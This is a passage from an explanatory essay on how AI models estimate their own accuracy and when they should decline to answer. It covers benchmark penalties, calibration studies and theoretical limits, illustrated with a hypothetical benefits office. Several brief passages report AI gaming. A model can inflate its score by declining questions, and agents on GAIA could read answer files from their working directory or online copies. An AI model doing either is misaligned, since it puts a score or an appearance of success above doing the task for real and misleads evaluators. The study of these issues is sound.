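No single penalty suits every use. If a wrong answer is nine times as bad as a right one is good, Fable's results are worth about 79 − 9 × 12 = −29 points per 100 questions, so the office would be better off with no answers. At a penalty of 1, the same results rank first in the table. Kalai and colleagues agree that the ideal penalty depends on the application and its users, and consider it impractical to tailor tests to each one, but they argue that the exact number matters less if the prompt states it. A model that adjusts well to any stated threshold can be the best at all of them, even if the tester picked the thresholds at random. If the penalty is unstated, one model may be best for cautious users and another for everyone else.

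That reply works only if models can follow the threshold, and the SimpleQA experiment suggests that the four models tested at the time could not do so reliably. If models learn to follow it, the office could state a threshold of 0.90 in its prompt and would not need a benchmark that happened to weigh wrong answers against declined ones the way the office does.

Some tasks may need no penalty for wrong answers. In *AA-Omniscience* (2025), the post that launched the benchmark, Artificial Analysis says that models should never make up facts but that attempts that might fail are useful in work such as coding. Kalai and colleagues want stated thresholds in the main coding tests too, including SWE-bench. The right threshold depends largely on what happens to a failed attempt. If an automatic test will catch the failure, it does little harm, and a threshold close to zero is appropriate. The threshold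 should be higher if a faulty repair would go straight into use.

A model can also game these measures by declining to answer. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that, at launch, a model that declined every question would have scored 0 and ranked fourth of 36. They reply that no model came close to doing this, since the lowest share of questions attempted was 42% and the next lowest 65%. They also suggest reducing the penalty for a wrong answer to half a point, which would give a model that answers everything and gets half right a score of 25 instead of 0. The leading model now has a net score of 67, so a model that declined every question would no longer come close to the top.

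A model that declined every question would still have a perfect hallucination rate. Artificial Analysis counts accuracy and the hallucination rate separately in its overall Intelligence Index, with weights of 10% and 5%. Such a model would get the full 5 points for not hallucinating, as many as a model that answered everything and got half right would get from both parts together. A developer could not top the index this way, but could slightly raise a weak model's score by making it more reluctant to answer.

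Users may dislike a chatbot that often declines to answer. The cautious model in OpenAI's comparison left more than half of the SimpleQA questions unanswered, and some users might prefer a guess. Under the proposal by Kalai and colleagues, they could ask for one by setting the threshold to zero, which amounts to telling the model to make its best guess. Kalai and colleagues also point out that a model can express doubt without refusing, by hedging, asking a question or leaving out a detail. For example, "sometime in autumn" may be a useful answer about a birthday when the model would have to guess the exact date. Their scoring rule has only three categories, right, wrong and "I don't know", so it doesn't account for such answers. They accept this simplification because it is still better than scoring answers only as right or wrong. Neither they nor OpenAI offer evidence of how often users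 would choose the more cautious setting.

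## What current models know about their own errors

A model can decline the right questions only if it has some signal of which of its answers are likely to be wrong. There are six main ways to get this signal from a language model. Some require access to the model's internal calculations, while others need only its replies.

### Six sources of confidence

Suppose a claimant asks the office's chatbot when the hardship fund closes, and it replies "30 June". The office could estimate the chance that this is right in any of these ways:

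| Source | How the office gets the number | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Multiply the probabilities of the words in the answer | The model's output probabilities |
| Stated confidence | Ask the chatbot for a percentage | Replies only |
| Agreement | Ask the question ten times and count the matching answers | Replies only, at ten times the cost |
| P(True) | Ask whether "30 June" is true and compare the model's scores for "True" and "False" | The model's output probabilities |
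| Probe | Apply a fitted formula to the numbers inside the network | Internal states and graded examples |
| Separate verifier | Have a second model score the question and answer | A second model, and often graded examples |

Token probabilities are the easiest measure of confidence to obtain, because the model already computes them. At each step, it gives every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) a probability. If "30" has a probability of 0.8 and "June" then has 0.9, the answer "30 June" has a probability of 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. This is the chance of that exact wording, so it can be too low when a correct answer has several possible wordings. Multiple-choice tests avoid that problem, because researchers need only the probabilities of the letters A to D. But chatbots often open with a word such as "Sure", and *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero,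 Mager and von der Wense, 2026) reports that the probabilities of a chatbot's first token match its accuracy poorly.

A model generates its stated confidence as text, just as it generates its answer, so a stated "90%" may not match the token probabilities. Some researchers ask for words instead of percentages. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues offer seven options from "very low" to "very high" and convert them into evenly spaced numbers from 0 to 1.

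In the agreement method, variation among a chatbot's answers to the same question counts as a sign of doubt. If the chatbot answers "30 June" in seven of ten attempts, its confidence in that answer is 0.7. With longer answers, a program first has to group the replies that mean the same thing.

For P(True), the model reads the question and a proposed answer and judges whether the answer is true. If s₁ is its score for "True" as the next token and s₂ is its score for "False", then

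P(True) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(s₁ − s₂))

Equal scores give 0.50, and a lead of 2 for "True" gives 0.88. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) calculate this number from the two scores, rather than having the model write it, and then correct it with Platt scaling.

A probe uses the model's hidden state, the list of numbers the network computes from the text it is processing. It multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results and converts the total into a confidence between 0 and 1. Researchers choose the weights using questions where they already know how well the model did.

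A separate verifier can be a stronger model, like the two that judged GPT-4o-mini's database queries in Richardson's study. It can also be a copy of the answering model, retrained to grade answers.

### From base models to chatbots

Much of this work builds on *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022), which studied P(True), the probability a model assigns to its own answer being true. Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict whether their own answers would be correct, and found that a probe did this better than a model trained to write out its prediction.

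Since then, researchers have learned more about what happens when developers turn a base model, which only continues text, into a chatbot. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared the two versions of six open models on MMLU, whose multiple-choice questions cover 57 subjects. They also separated the effect of the training from that of the chat format, which marks each passage as coming from the user or the model. The averages over the six models were:

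| Version | Accuracy | ECE of token probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 68% | 0.06 |
| After post-training, without the chat format | 72% | 0.19 |
| After post-training, with the chat format | 73% | 0.22 |

Post-training made the models slightly more accurate but much worse calibrated, and the chat format made calibration slightly worse still. The effect varied widely between models. In chat format, the larger Llama model had an ECE of 0.11 and the smaller Gemma model had an ECE of 0.42. One proposed cause is that reward models, which score responses during post-training, give higher scores to confident responses whether or not they are right.

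Asking models to state their confidence did not fix their calibration. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked for a percentage in chat format, the six ECEs ranged from 0.41 to 0.71, and P(True) did better than the stated percentage for every model. Earlier work by Tian and colleagues (2023) had found that stated confidence was better calibrated than token probabilities in models of this kind. The newer comparison puts stated confidence at a disadvantage because the researchers asked about each of the four options separately, so a model could state 80% for all of them, whereas the token probabilities of the four options cannot add up to more than 1.

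A model's stated or calculated confidences in the four options of a multiple-choice question should add up to 100%, since only one option is right. In the normal chat setup, their sum averaged between 198% and 315%, depending on the method.

### Answers presented as the model's own

Part of this excess depends on who appears to have given the answer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues placed the same answer either in the model's own turn or in the user's message, then asked the model how likely the answer was to be right. All six models expressed higher confidence when the answer appeared to be their own, by an average of 16 percentage points for P(True), 18 for stated percentages and 27 for confidence in words.

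The quality of the answer cannot explain the difference, because the wording was identical. Sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with their users, would have the opposite effect, raising confidence in the user's answers. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that a model treats an answer in its own turn as one it would have given only if it was confident in it. But the model had not necessarily chosen the answer, since the researchers inserted each of the four options, including the three wrong ones.

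The effect also appeared on mathematical word problems, on TruthfulQA and on MMLU questions without answer options. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 showed it on MMLU, with differences of 8, 11 and 22 percentage points for the same three methods. All these questions have definite answers, so the size of the effect on essays or advice is unknown.

To use this finding, an operator can copy the model's answer into a user's message before asking for a confidence. This requires no retraining, and it improved calibration in most of the tests. It may do less for discrimination, which Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues did not measure with AUROC. If it lowered confidence equally for right and wrong answers, a supervisor would still pick the same files to reread. But there is some sign that it could help discrimination too, because one cluster of wrong answers had a confidence of up to 60% when presented as the model's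 own and close to 0 when presented as the user's.

### Training a model to predict its accuracy

If models estimate their accuracy poorly, developers can train them to do better. In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten small open models to do this and examined what the models had learned.

The researchers used multiple-choice questions on science and other academic subjects, medicine and arithmetic. The models answered without writing out any reasoning, so each question tested mainly whether the model had the answer. The researchers recorded the probability that the model assigned to the right option, which they call its accuracy on that question. They then trained a copy of the model, together with a probe, to predict this accuracy before seeing any answer. They trained on about 90% of the questions and tested on the rest, which came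 from different topics, such as ophthalmology or philosophy.

Before training, the models' stated confidence was almost unrelated to their accuracy on the test questions, with an average correlation of 0.04. After training, the correlation between the probe's output and accuracy was 0.73. Some of this gain may come from measuring confidence with a probe instead of asking the model for a number, since the comparison changed both this and the training. The trained copy could no longer answer questions, so an operator would have to run the original model for the answer and the copy for the confidence.

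Yax and colleagues then asked whether the probe was really predicting accuracy or something that usually goes with it. The alternative was output consistency, which measures how far the model concentrates its probability on one option. If H is the entropy of the model's probabilities over M options, which is highest when they are all equal, then

consistency = 1 − H ÷ log M

Consistency is 0 if all the options are equally likely and 1 if one option has all the probability. If a model gives one of four options a probability of 0.97 and the others 0.01 each, its consistency is 0.88 whichever option it favours. Its accuracy on the question is 0.97 if the favoured option is right, but 0.01 if it is wrong.

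The two quantities therefore differ most when a model reliably picks the same wrong answer, and those questions show what the probe has learned. On the medical test, Qwen3.5-9B's confidence had a correlation of 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. The probe gave high confidence to many questions on which the model's accuracy was close to zero. It also never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the level of a random guess, although the model's accuracy was lower than that on many questions. A prediction below 25% would mean that the model's favourite answer was less likely to be right than a random pick, and a model with that information could have chosen a different answer.

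On arithmetic, the same model's confidence correlated 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. The arithmetic test questions also came from a separate category, but they closely resembled the training questions. Yax and colleagues suspected that this resemblance explained the result, so they tested every trained model on every set of questions. When models were trained on arithmetic, their confidence followed accuracy on arithmetic but consistency on science and medicine. When they were trained on science or medicine, it followed consistency on all the sets.

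The pattern also held for individual questions. The researchers measured how far each of 38,581 test questions was from the most similar training questions, using a program that places texts with related meanings close together. The greater the distance, the more closely confidence matched consistency instead of accuracy. The correlation was 0.49, so distance accounts for about a quarter of the variation.

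Yax and colleagues compare the two signals to first-person and third-person knowledge. A model can detect how concentrated its own answers are on any question, and this signal appeared early in training. To learn that it is usually wrong about a subject, it needs graded examples from that subject, as an outside observer would. This second signal appeared later and did not carry over to other subjects.

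Consistency is still useful because the more competent a model is, the more often its consistent answers are right. This is why the probe could have a correlation of 0.73 with accuracy even though it mostly followed consistency. An office that wanted to find its chatbot's consistent mistakes about the hardship fund would have to train the probe on graded answers about the fund or something very similar.

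These results come from models with roughly 3 to 9 billion parameters, compressed to save memory. A larger model that writes out its reasoning could check one part of an answer against another, but this experiment does not show whether such a model would notice more of its consistent errors. Yax and colleagues cite a study by Caziot and Mamassian (2021) in which people's confidence in what they saw also reflected the consistency of their judgements more closely than their accuracy.

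### Training with rewards

Reinforcement learning is a less direct way to teach self-assessment. The model produces answers, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. One such method, RLCR, rewards correct answers and a good Brier score. In Yu and colleagues' tests on three small models, it improved calibration (lower ECE) but made the models' confidence worse at separating correct answers from incorrect ones (lower AUROC).

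This can happen even though the Brier score rewards discrimination too. A model that is right 80% of the time and always gives 100% confidence has a Brier score of 0.20. If it learns to give 80% every time, like System B, its score improves to 0.16, although it hasn't learned which of its answers are wrong.

Terven and colleagues rewarded Qwen3-14B, an open model, for its decisions to answer or abstain on short factual questions. The prompt included a threshold t. A right answer scored 1 − t, a wrong one scored −t, and "I don't know" scored 0. As in the scoring Kalai and colleagues propose, answering had a higher expected score than abstaining only if the chance of being right was above t.

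Four versions of reinforcement learning, each run from three random starting points, gave inconclusive results. For example, the version that adjusted the penalty to the stated threshold did better than the version with a fixed penalty in two of the three runs and worse in the third.

The arithmetic of the method may explain the variation that Terven and colleagues saw, though they do not claim this. The method judges each response by comparing its score with those of other responses to the same question. If all the responses are answers, a higher threshold lowers every score by the same amount, so the comparison doesn't change. The model can learn from the penalty only if some of its responses to a question are answers and others are "I don't know".

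They also trained a separate verifier without changing the answering model. The verifier was an adapted copy of Qwen3-14B, trained on 8,000 graded answers to 2,000 questions. The system showed an answer only if the verifier's confidence exceeded the threshold. The table combines the results for thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85. The training questions and the first test came from TriviaQA, while NQ-Open is a different collection of factual questions.

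| Method | Coverage, TriviaQA | Risk, TriviaQA | Coverage, NQ-Open | Risk, NQ-Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold stated in the prompt, no training | 79.4% | 42.9% | 57.1% | 74.1% |
| Best version of reinforcement learning | 27.6% | 22.1% | 10.0% | 48.5% |
| P(True) after Platt scaling | 20.2% | 23.0% | 10.7% | 63.6% |
| Trained verifier | 30.9% | 14.5% | 9.5% | 43.0% |

On TriviaQA, the verifier released 50% more answers than P(True), with a lower error rate. The difference was largest at the threshold of 0.85, where P(True) released two of 2,000 answers and the verifier released about a fifth. The verifier's AUROC was 0.85, compared with 0.78 for P(True). Terven and colleagues readjusted P(True) using the same 8,000 graded answers to test whether those answers alone explained the improvement, but this made almost no difference. The verifier must have learned to use something in the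 questions and answers that P(True) had missed.

The verifier's ranking of answers also carried over to NQ-Open, where AUROC rose from 0.65 to 0.79, but its calibration did not. At a threshold of 0.65, only 54% of the answers it released were correct, and at 0.85 only 66% were. Under the scoring rule, a system that always answered "I don't know" would have scored higher.

The grading explains some of this failure. A program marked an answer right only if it matched a reference answer exactly, apart from formatting details. In a review of 150 responses, 40 that the program had marked wrong turned out to be right. After the grades for the reviewed answers were corrected, the verifier's score on NQ-Open was still slightly negative, but no longer clearly negative. The advantage on TriviaQA remained.

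The verifier's ranking on NQ-Open may have improved because it got better at detecting hesitation, a skill that transfers more easily to new data. That could reconcile the improvement with the finding by Yax and colleagues that knowledge of accuracy transfers poorly to data unlike the training data. Terven and colleagues did not measure consistency, so we can't tell from their results whether this happened. The verifier also saw the proposed answer, whereas the probes of Yax and colleagues predicted accuracy from the question alone.

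### Agents that rate their own work

An agent has more evidence for judging its own work than a model that answers a single question, because it can review its searches, calculations and error messages. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic as agents, all released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used the 26 valid airline tasks from tau-bench and 165 tasks from GAIA, a test in which agents browse the web, read files and combine what they find to answer questions. Each agent attempted every task five times. After each attempt, the researchers showed the agent its full history and asked how confident it was that it had succeeded.

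They found that calibration had improved noticeably in recent models, and that Claude models were especially well calibrated on both tests. Discrimination had generally improved on tau-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. Both calibration and discrimination were modestly worse on GAIA's harder tasks.

Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the team's dashboard, publishes the results. It reports calibration as 1 minus ECE, which the following tables convert back to ECE. These are three of the tau-bench results, from Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and the matching pages for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5:

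| Agent | Released | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | 20.5% | 0.67 | 0.41 |
| GPT-5.2, without extended reasoning | December 2025 | 60.3% | 0.27 | 0.57 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 79.5% | 0.11 | 0.72 |

Much of the fall in ECE could come from higher accuracy alone, rather than from a gain in self-knowledge. If an agent is overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE. On that assumption, average confidence was about 0.88 for Claude 3 Haiku, 0.88 for GPT-5.2 and 0.91 for GPT-5.5. All three may have reported about 90% confidence on average while success rates rose towards that figure. If Claude 3 Haiku had succeeded on 79.5% of the tasks and remained equally confident, its ECE would have been about 0.08, lower than that of GPT-5.5.

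AUROC doesn't improve in this way, so the rise from 0.57 to 0.72 is better evidence of progress. But it rests on little data, because GPT-5.5 failed about a fifth of its attempts, equivalent to five of 26 tasks. The paper's formula gives ties no credit instead of half. If the dashboard uses that formula, the lowest value, Claude 3 Haiku's 0.41, could come from repeating the same confidence and doesn't necessarily mean that the model was more confident when it failed.

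GAIA has more tasks, and Princeton's *Benchmark: GAIA* lists the results for all 15 agents. Sorting them by accuracy and averaging each group of five gives:

| Agents | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate five | 72% | 0.16 | 0.70 |
| Middle five | 44% | 0.28 | 0.76 |
| Least accurate five | 26% | 0.44 | 0.71 |

More accurate agents were better calibrated, but no better at separating their successes from their failures. The most accurate agent succeeded on 79.2% of attempts and had the lowest AUROC, 0.57, while the least accurate succeeded on 12.9% and had an AUROC of 0.73. GPT-5.5 had an accuracy of 62.8% on GAIA, according to Princeton's *Agent: GPT-5.5*. Its ECE was 0.12 and its AUROC was 0.76.

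One agent, which was 68.5% accurate, did well on both measures, with an ECE of 0.03 and an AUROC of 0.80. Its average confidence must have been within three points of its accuracy, so it was not reporting 90% every time. For an operator who reviews the least confident results, this agent is about as good as the most accurate one, since both have an AUGRC of about 0.09.

Newer models may have learned something about their errors even though AUROC on GAIA stayed flat. The researchers' prompt asked agents to consider whether they had found clear information and whether anything had gone wrong. A weak agent that could not open a file had an obvious reason to report low confidence. If stronger agents no longer fail so visibly, their remaining failures may be ones that look like successes, which are harder to recognise. Newer agents would then face a harder test of self-assessment, but their operators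 still cannot tell which results to check.

The study has other limits. It used one software framework for each benchmark and one way of asking for confidence. The agents rated their work in the same conversation in which they did it, which inflated confidence in experiments by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues. Presenting the work as someone else's might have produced lower ratings. The team also had to fix its GAIA software because agents could get the answers from a file in their working directory or from copies of the test online. Access to the answers would give agents a reason for confidence that they would lack in ordinary use.

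The newest agent in the study dates from May 2026, so none of these values describes the leading models of December 2026, such as Claude Fable 5.2. Claude Fable 5.2's results on AA-Omniscience cannot supply the missing values, because that test does not collect confidence numbers.

### Hesitation and confident errors

These signals are best at detecting when a model has no firm answer. Its probabilities then spread over several options, and its repeated attempts disagree. Probes detect this too, even on subjects far from their training data.

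The signals are much weaker on errors that a model repeats with confidence. If the chatbot learned last year's closing date for the hardship fund, it may give that date ten times out of ten, judge it to be true and state a confidence of 95%. Each signal depends on the same mistaken information, so combining them would not help much.

Suppose a system decides 1,000 claims and gets 200 wrong, and the office runs each claim through it ten times. All ten attempts agree on 780 claims, of which 80 are wrong. They disagree on the other 220, of which 120 are wrong. A supervisor who rereads those 220 files, 22% of the total, will find 60% of the errors. The AUROC is 0.74, similar to the agents' results on GAIA. But about 10% of the other 780 decisions are wrong, and no confidence threshold can reduce that figure because the system has the same confidence in all of them.

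The models in these studies learned to recognise such errors only from graded answers. In the arithmetic tests by Yax and colleagues, the trained copy of a model learned from the answer key where the original failed, so its confidence fell on questions that the original consistently got wrong. To grade answers about the hardship fund, somebody would first have to look up the closing date.

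## Errors a system cannot detect by itself

Better training can teach a model to recognise more of its errors, but it would still miss some because neither the case nor the model contains the information needed to detect them. Results in statistics, computer science and philosophy describe what a system cannot find out about itself, though most of them are narrower than they first sound.

### When the right answers change

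Suppose the benefits office tests System A in March and sets its threshold at 0.90, so the decisions on the 600 claims with a confidence of 0.95 go out without review. In April the government lowers the savings limit for one benefit, but nobody updates System A. The next 1,000 claims look just like the last 1,000, and System A again gives 600 of them a confidence of 0.95. It now pays 90 of those 600 claimants even though their savings are over the new limit.

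| | March | April |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the top group | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Right decisions in the top group | 570 in 600 (95%) | 480 in 600 (80%) |
| Overall error rate, calculated from confidence | 20% | 20% |
| Overall error rate, actual | 20% | 29% |
| AUROC | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Cost, if an error costs 10 and a review 1 | 700 | 1,600 |

At a confidence of 0.80, the whole group would have gone to a supervisor. As it is, the office would save money by switching System A off and reviewing every claim, which would cost 1,000.

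Distribution shift is a difference between the cases a system handles in use and those it was trained or tested on. Sometimes the mix of cases changes, for example when more self-employed people apply. A program can often detect that by comparing new files with old ones. In April, though, only the right answers change. System A receives the same inputs as before and computes the same numbers, so no confidence score based on those inputs could have fallen.

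Guarantees based on old records fail too. If the office had fixed its threshold in advance, the March records would have supported an upper bound of 6.7% on the error rate in the top group, but the rate is now 20%. Conformal prediction has the same weakness. It assumes that old and new cases are exchangeable, meaning that putting them in a different order would not change how probable they are (Vovk, 2012, *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*). Claims from before and after the new limit are not exchangeable, and neither were the old and new collections of questions when the thresholds for Terven and colleagues' verifier failed on the new one.

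### Guarantees for groups and for single cases

Even if nothing changes, a guarantee that holds on average can fail badly for some people. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) describes a hypothetical doctor who gives each patient a range for how far a drug will lower their blood pressure, and the range is right for 95% of patients. If 5% of the patients are under 25, the range could be wrong for all of them and the doctor would still be right 95% of the time.

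Vovk measured a milder gap in a spam filter that used conformal prediction with a permitted error rate of 5%. Over eight random splits of the data, the error rate averaged 5.75% overall, but 3.64% on genuine email and 9.06% on spam. Separate cut-offs for the two kinds of message brought both rates to just over 5%.

Ideally, the guarantee would hold for each case separately. Written out, the requirement is

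P(the set contains the right answer | this case) ≥ 1 − α

for almost every case, whatever the true pattern in the data. Vovk proved, building on work by Lei and Wasserman, that only useless methods can meet it when the exact same case has no chance of recurring. Such a method must include every possible answer, right or wrong, with a probability of at least 1 − α. With α = 0.1 and four possible next steps for a damaged parcel, its sets would contain at least 3.6 of the four on average. A program could do as well without looking at the parcel, by listing all four steps nine times in ten and none the tenth time.

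The proof compares two worlds that the method cannot tell apart:

1. Suppose a method learns from 1,000 past parcels, and that for some parcels it leaves "escalate" out of the set more than 10% of the time.
2. Among those parcels, pick a kind so rare that the past cases almost certainly include none. If it makes up one parcel in a million, the chance of this is 99.9%.
3. Imagine a second world that differs only in that "escalate" is always the right step for this rare kind. The past cases would almost certainly look the same, so the method would leave out "escalate" about as often as before.
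4. If the kind is rare enough, the method is still wrong about it more than 10% of the time in the second world. The guarantee had to hold in every world, so the method does not have it.

The theorem shows that nobody can guarantee that a system's confidence in a single case is right without assuming something about how cases resemble one another. The confidence may still be right without that guarantee. If similar patients respond similarly to a drug, for instance, some methods approach the guarantee as the data grow. And if identical cases recur often, the office can look up how they turned out.

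Barber and colleagues asked whether a method could guarantee something weaker, 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least a tenth of the patients. One crude method is to cut the overall error rate to 0.5%. Even if all the errors fell on one tenth of the patients, that tenth would have an error rate of only 5%. But the doctor's ranges would have to be very wide. They proved that no method can do essentially better if the guarantee covers every possible group of that size, including arbitrary collections of unrelated patients.

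The promise can be kept if someone chooses the groups in advance, such as men under 25 and men aged 25 to 35. The method of Barber and colleagues calculates a range for each large enough group that a patient belongs to and uses the widest. These ranges stay useful as long as the collection of groups is simple relative to the number of records. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) lists guarantees for groups among the ways to get partly around the impossibility. Vovk suggests keeping at least about 100 records in a typical category, so an office can have guarantees for self-employed claimants but not for one particular claimant.

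### A question that an error-free system must decline

A system could avoid errors altogether by abstaining whenever it was in doubt. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, prove that such a system must decline some questions that people can answer. They use three strict definitions:

- A system is accurate if it never makes a false claim. It answers correctly or abstains.
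- A group of people trusts a system if everyone in the group assumes that it is accurate.
- A system has human-level reasoning if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

No system can have all three properties. The proof resembles Gödel's and Turing's results about the limits of mathematics and computation. Suppose M is an accurate system for deciding whether a computer program always finishes or can run forever. We can write a program, G, that runs M on the question "Does G always finish?" G then loops forever if M answers "yes" and stops if M gives any other answer.

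If M answered "yes", G would run forever and the answer would be false, so M cannot answer "yes". G therefore stops. That makes "no" false as well, so M has to abstain. Anyone who trusts M can follow this reasoning and conclude that G stops, but M cannot give that answer.

This sketch assumes that M always finishes and makes no random choices. The full proof avoids both assumptions by having the program check a written record of a run of M instead of running M itself. Panigrahy and Sharan extend the result to planning and to checking whether a program ever does something harmful. In another version, they treat how often M answers "yes" as its confidence and require this to be within 0.25 of the true probability that the program finishes, for each program separately. This is stricter than ordinary calibration, which concerns averages over groups. In this version, if M always finishes, there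 is a program that provably finishes with a probability of at least 0.99, but on which M always abstains.

M makes no mistake about G. The theorem limits how many questions an accurate system can answer, not how many of its errors it can detect. The human proof also assumes that M never errs, so if M does err, people who trust it may "prove" something false.

Panigrahy and Sharan accept that G exists only to defeat M, and that M may still solve a vast number of ordinary problems. But they think it is worth knowing which barriers no accurate and trusted system can cross, and they suggest that general-purpose systems might plausibly face self-referential questions. They add that developers could train a new version of M to handle G, but a new program built around that version would defeat it too. To the objection that people also reason badly, they reply that they claim only that people can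 solve some problems the system cannot, not that people are better overall.

But a person can have the same problem. Suppose someone asks Ann, "Will you answer 'no' to this question?" Both "yes" and "no" would be false, so if Ann never says anything false, she has to stay silent. A bystander who trusts her can correctly say that she will not answer "no". The bystander can do this because they are not Ann, and a second AI system could have the same advantage over M.

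### Knowing without knowing that one knows

A system might also have good grounds for an answer without being able to tell that they are good. The philosopher Timothy Williamson argued in 2000 that this is sometimes true of people. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The KK (Knowing that One Knows) Principle*, he was arguing against the view that anyone who knows something is also in a position to know that they know it.

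He begins with feeling cold, which seems to be something a person can always tell:

1. A woman feels freezing at dawn, warms up very slowly and feels hot by noon. She pays attention to how she feels all morning, but notices no change from one millisecond to the next.
2. A belief is not knowledge if it could easily have been false. So if she knows at one moment that she feels cold, she must still feel cold a millisecond later.
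3. Suppose that she knows she feels cold whenever she does. Then, by step 2, if she feels cold at one moment, she also feels cold at the next.
4. Repeating step 3 all morning leads to the conclusion that she feels cold at noon, which is false.

If step 2 is right, she must at some moment feel cold without being in a position to know it. Knowledge can fade just as gradually. Suppose a clerk reads dates from a series of increasingly blurred scans, and knows the first dates but not the last. On Williamson's view, she can read some scan in between well enough to know the date, but not well enough to know that she knows it.

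Most replies attack step 2. Neta and Rohrbaugh describe someone drinking pure water beside a lottery winner who would have poisoned it if she had lost. The drinker seems to know that the water is pure, though this belief could easily have been false. Weatherson argues in *Luminous Margins* (2004) that Williamson uses the wrong form of the rule. Berker points out in *Luminosity Regained* that the rule excludes only false beliefs in similar cases. If the woman in Williamson's example stopped believing that she felt cold as soon as she stopped feeling cold, she would never hold that belief falsely, and step 2 would not follow. Williamson must therefore assume that beliefs do not follow feelings so exactly. *Are We Luminous* defends the argument by arguing that it needs only an empirical assumption about how creatures like us form beliefs. Whether the argument applies to an AI system would then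 depend on how the system forms beliefs, if it has any.

Selective prediction can work even if Williamson is right, because it does not require certainty about every borderline case. The clerk can give the blurred date a confidence of 0.6 and set the file aside.

### Checking a gauge against itself

If a developer wants to show that a system is reliable but has no graded records, the easiest substitute is the system's own output. Jonathan Vogel's 2000 example of a driver called Roxanne shows the problem with this. Her car has a reliable fuel gauge, but she does not know this. In the version in Barnett's *What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?* (2013), the gauge reads "full" on the first day, so Roxanne believes that the tank is full and notes that the gauge was right. The next day it reads "¼", and she notes that it was right again. After ten days the gauge has a perfect record, and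 she concludes that it is reliable.

Philosophers call this bootstrapping. A broken gauge would have had the same perfect record. Vogel used the example against reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified, or counts as knowledge, if a reliable process produced it. Each of Roxanne's steps is reliable, so the theory implies that she has learned something about her gauge.

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity*, Stewart Cohen showed in 2002 that the problem extends to any theory on which a source can give us knowledge before we know that it is reliable. But if we always had to establish reliability first, we could never start, because checking one source means relying on another. William Alston argued that nobody can show that perception is reliable without using perception. *Proper bootstrapping* (Douven and Kelp, 2013) defends reliabilism by arguing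 that modest restrictions on bootstrapping are enough to block the objection. Few philosophers defend Roxanne's reasoning, but its critics disagree about why it is wrong.

If System A wrote the answer key for its own 1,000 decisions, it would score 100%. Asking a chatbot "Are you sure?" is closer to what Barnett calls self-verification. His example is an island where some people always tell the truth, some always lie and some answer at random. A visitor asks a man there whether he is truthful, and the man says yes, but a liar would also say yes.

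A system's confidence in its own work can still be informative. In March, System A's confidence separates its right decisions from its wrong ones fairly well, but the office knows this only because someone graded the decisions. Asking a model the same question repeatedly can also expose some errors without grading, but not those it makes every time. The philosopher Alvin Goldman similarly argued that we would notice contradictions if our eyesight failed at random, but might notice nothing if it failed in the same way every time.

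### Two systems with the same errors

A second system can catch an error that the first makes every time, but only if it does not make the same error. Suppose the office adds another system that is also 80% accurate, and a supervisor reviews the claims they disagree on. Every decision is to pay or refuse, so when both systems are wrong, they agree and the supervisor does not review the claim.

| Errors that both systems make | Claims on which they agree | Error rate on those claims | System A's errors that go to review |
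|---|---|---|---|
| 40 (independent errors) | 680 | 6% | 160 |
| 150 | 900 | 17% | 50 |
| 200 | 1,000 | 20% | 0 |

The more errors the systems share, the more often they agree and the weaker their agreement is as evidence that they are correct. The office cannot tell from the agreement alone whether the systems share many errors. Two systems that were each about 95% accurate, with independent errors, would also agree on about 900 claims, but only about 3 of those decisions would be wrong, not 150. To distinguish the two situations, someone has to grade a sample of the claims on which the systems agree.

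Two copies of one model are likely to share many errors, and so are two models that learned from the same outdated guidance. Using a different model can help, as it did when Richardson combined two models' judgments of database queries, but it does not guarantee that the errors will be independent.

### What outside evidence can add

Roxanne could check her gauge with a dipstick. Unlike her ten-day record, this is a test the gauge could fail. Some philosophers similarly hold that a person knows something only if they would not believe it if it were false. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this condition seems to rule out some ordinary knowledge based on past experience. It is still a good test for an evaluation, which should give a worse result if the system is worse.

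Independent labels pass that test, because System A's score can fall if staff grade claims without using its answers. The staff also need to know about the new savings limit, or they will make the same 90 mistakes.

An audit has to include decisions in which the system is confident. A supervisor who rereads only the 400 claims below the threshold in April will find the usual number of errors, because the new errors are all among the high-confidence claims. Complaints will not reveal them either, since people who were wrongly paid have little reason to appeal.

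Suppose staff instead grade 50 random claims from the top group each month and investigate if they find six or more errors. At the old error rate of 5%, they would raise a false alarm in about 4% of months. At the new rate of 20%, they would raise the alarm in about 95% of months. The audit would show that something had changed, but not which of the other 550 decisions were wrong. To find those, staff would have to notice that most of the errors involved savings.

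A checker can find a system's errors even if it is less capable than the system. A short program that compared each claimant's savings with the current limit would find all 90 new errors, even though it could not decide claims. Proof checkers are useful for the same reason. The savings program would miss a mistake about a claimant's income, and it would fail like System A if nobody updated its limit. The office would still need the audit, preferably by staff who look up the rules themselves.

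## How people and AI divide decisions

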